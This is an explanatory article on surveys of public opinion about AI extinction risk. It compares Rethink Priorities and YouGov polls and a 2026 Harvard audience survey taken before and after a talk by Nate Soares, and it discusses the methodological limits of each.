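Few people choose AI when asked which danger is most likely to end humanity. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and estimated that 4% of the population would pick AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Yet 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. At least 18% therefore held this view but picked something else as the most likely cause.

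A question about the most likely cause of catastrophe can't distinguish people who rank AI a close second from those who dismiss it altogether. Someone who gives nuclear war 30% and AI 29% picks nuclear war, as does someone who gives nuclear war 0.01% and AI 0%.

The ranking also depends on whether the poll mentions AI. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. The table compares the results with those of a 2023 YouGov poll in which people could choose up to three causes from a list.

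| Cause | Own words (2024) | Chosen from a list (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly everyone in the first poll named three causes, while people in the second chose about two on average, so most causes should have been named by a larger share of people in the first. But the share naming AI in the first poll was only about half the share choosing it in the second. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unless somebody mentions it, or may fear looking silly for bringing it up. Climate change and nuclear war also swapped ranks, though the 2024 poll counted general answers such as "war" separately.

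Rethink Priorities points out that such answers don't show how likely people think each danger is. In its earlier survey, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was around 15%, five times the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts. People can therefore rank AI low and still give it a high probability.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

In March 2026, people at a public event at Harvard University answered one question about the probability of AI catastrophe and another about its priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the survey both before and after the event. They heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a conversation in which the host raised counterarguments, and then audience questions. The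 priority question used the exact wording of the 2023 statement.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Gave a probability of at least 40% | 57% | 65% |
| Agreed that AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Agreed strongly | 73% | 85% |

On the probability question, 29 people moved to a higher band, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same band. On the priority question, the total share who agreed barely changed, but the share who strongly agreed rose by 12 percentage points. The median answer on priority was "strongly agree" both times, so anyone looking only at medians would conclude that the event had changed people's estimates of the risk but not their priorities.

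That conclusion would be wrong, because nearly three quarters of the audience had already chosen the highest level of agreement. Of the roughly 24 people who hadn't, a net 11 or so moved up to it. The probability question could also miss changes of opinion, because its lowest band was "under 5%". Somebody whose estimate rose fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4%, would have stayed in that band.

Whether people agreed that AI should be a global priority showed little about how high their probability estimates were. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed but only 57% gave a probability of at least 40%, so at least 36% agreed while giving a lower probability. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed with the same sentence, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. These figures can't show whether the groups disagreed about the danger or about what deserves to be a priority.

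The talk had the most effect on people who knew little about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their probability and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their probability and none raised it. This suggests that experts' estimates are harder to change, though ten people are too few to be sure.

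Soares co-wrote the study, it had no control group, and people who had just heard an author's warning may have felt some pressure to agree with it. The survey also asked for the probability of only one danger. Some people may have become more pessimistic about every danger, which would have raised the probability they gave for AI without changing how it compared with nuclear war. Asking for the probability of extinction by nuclear war both times would have shown whether that happened.
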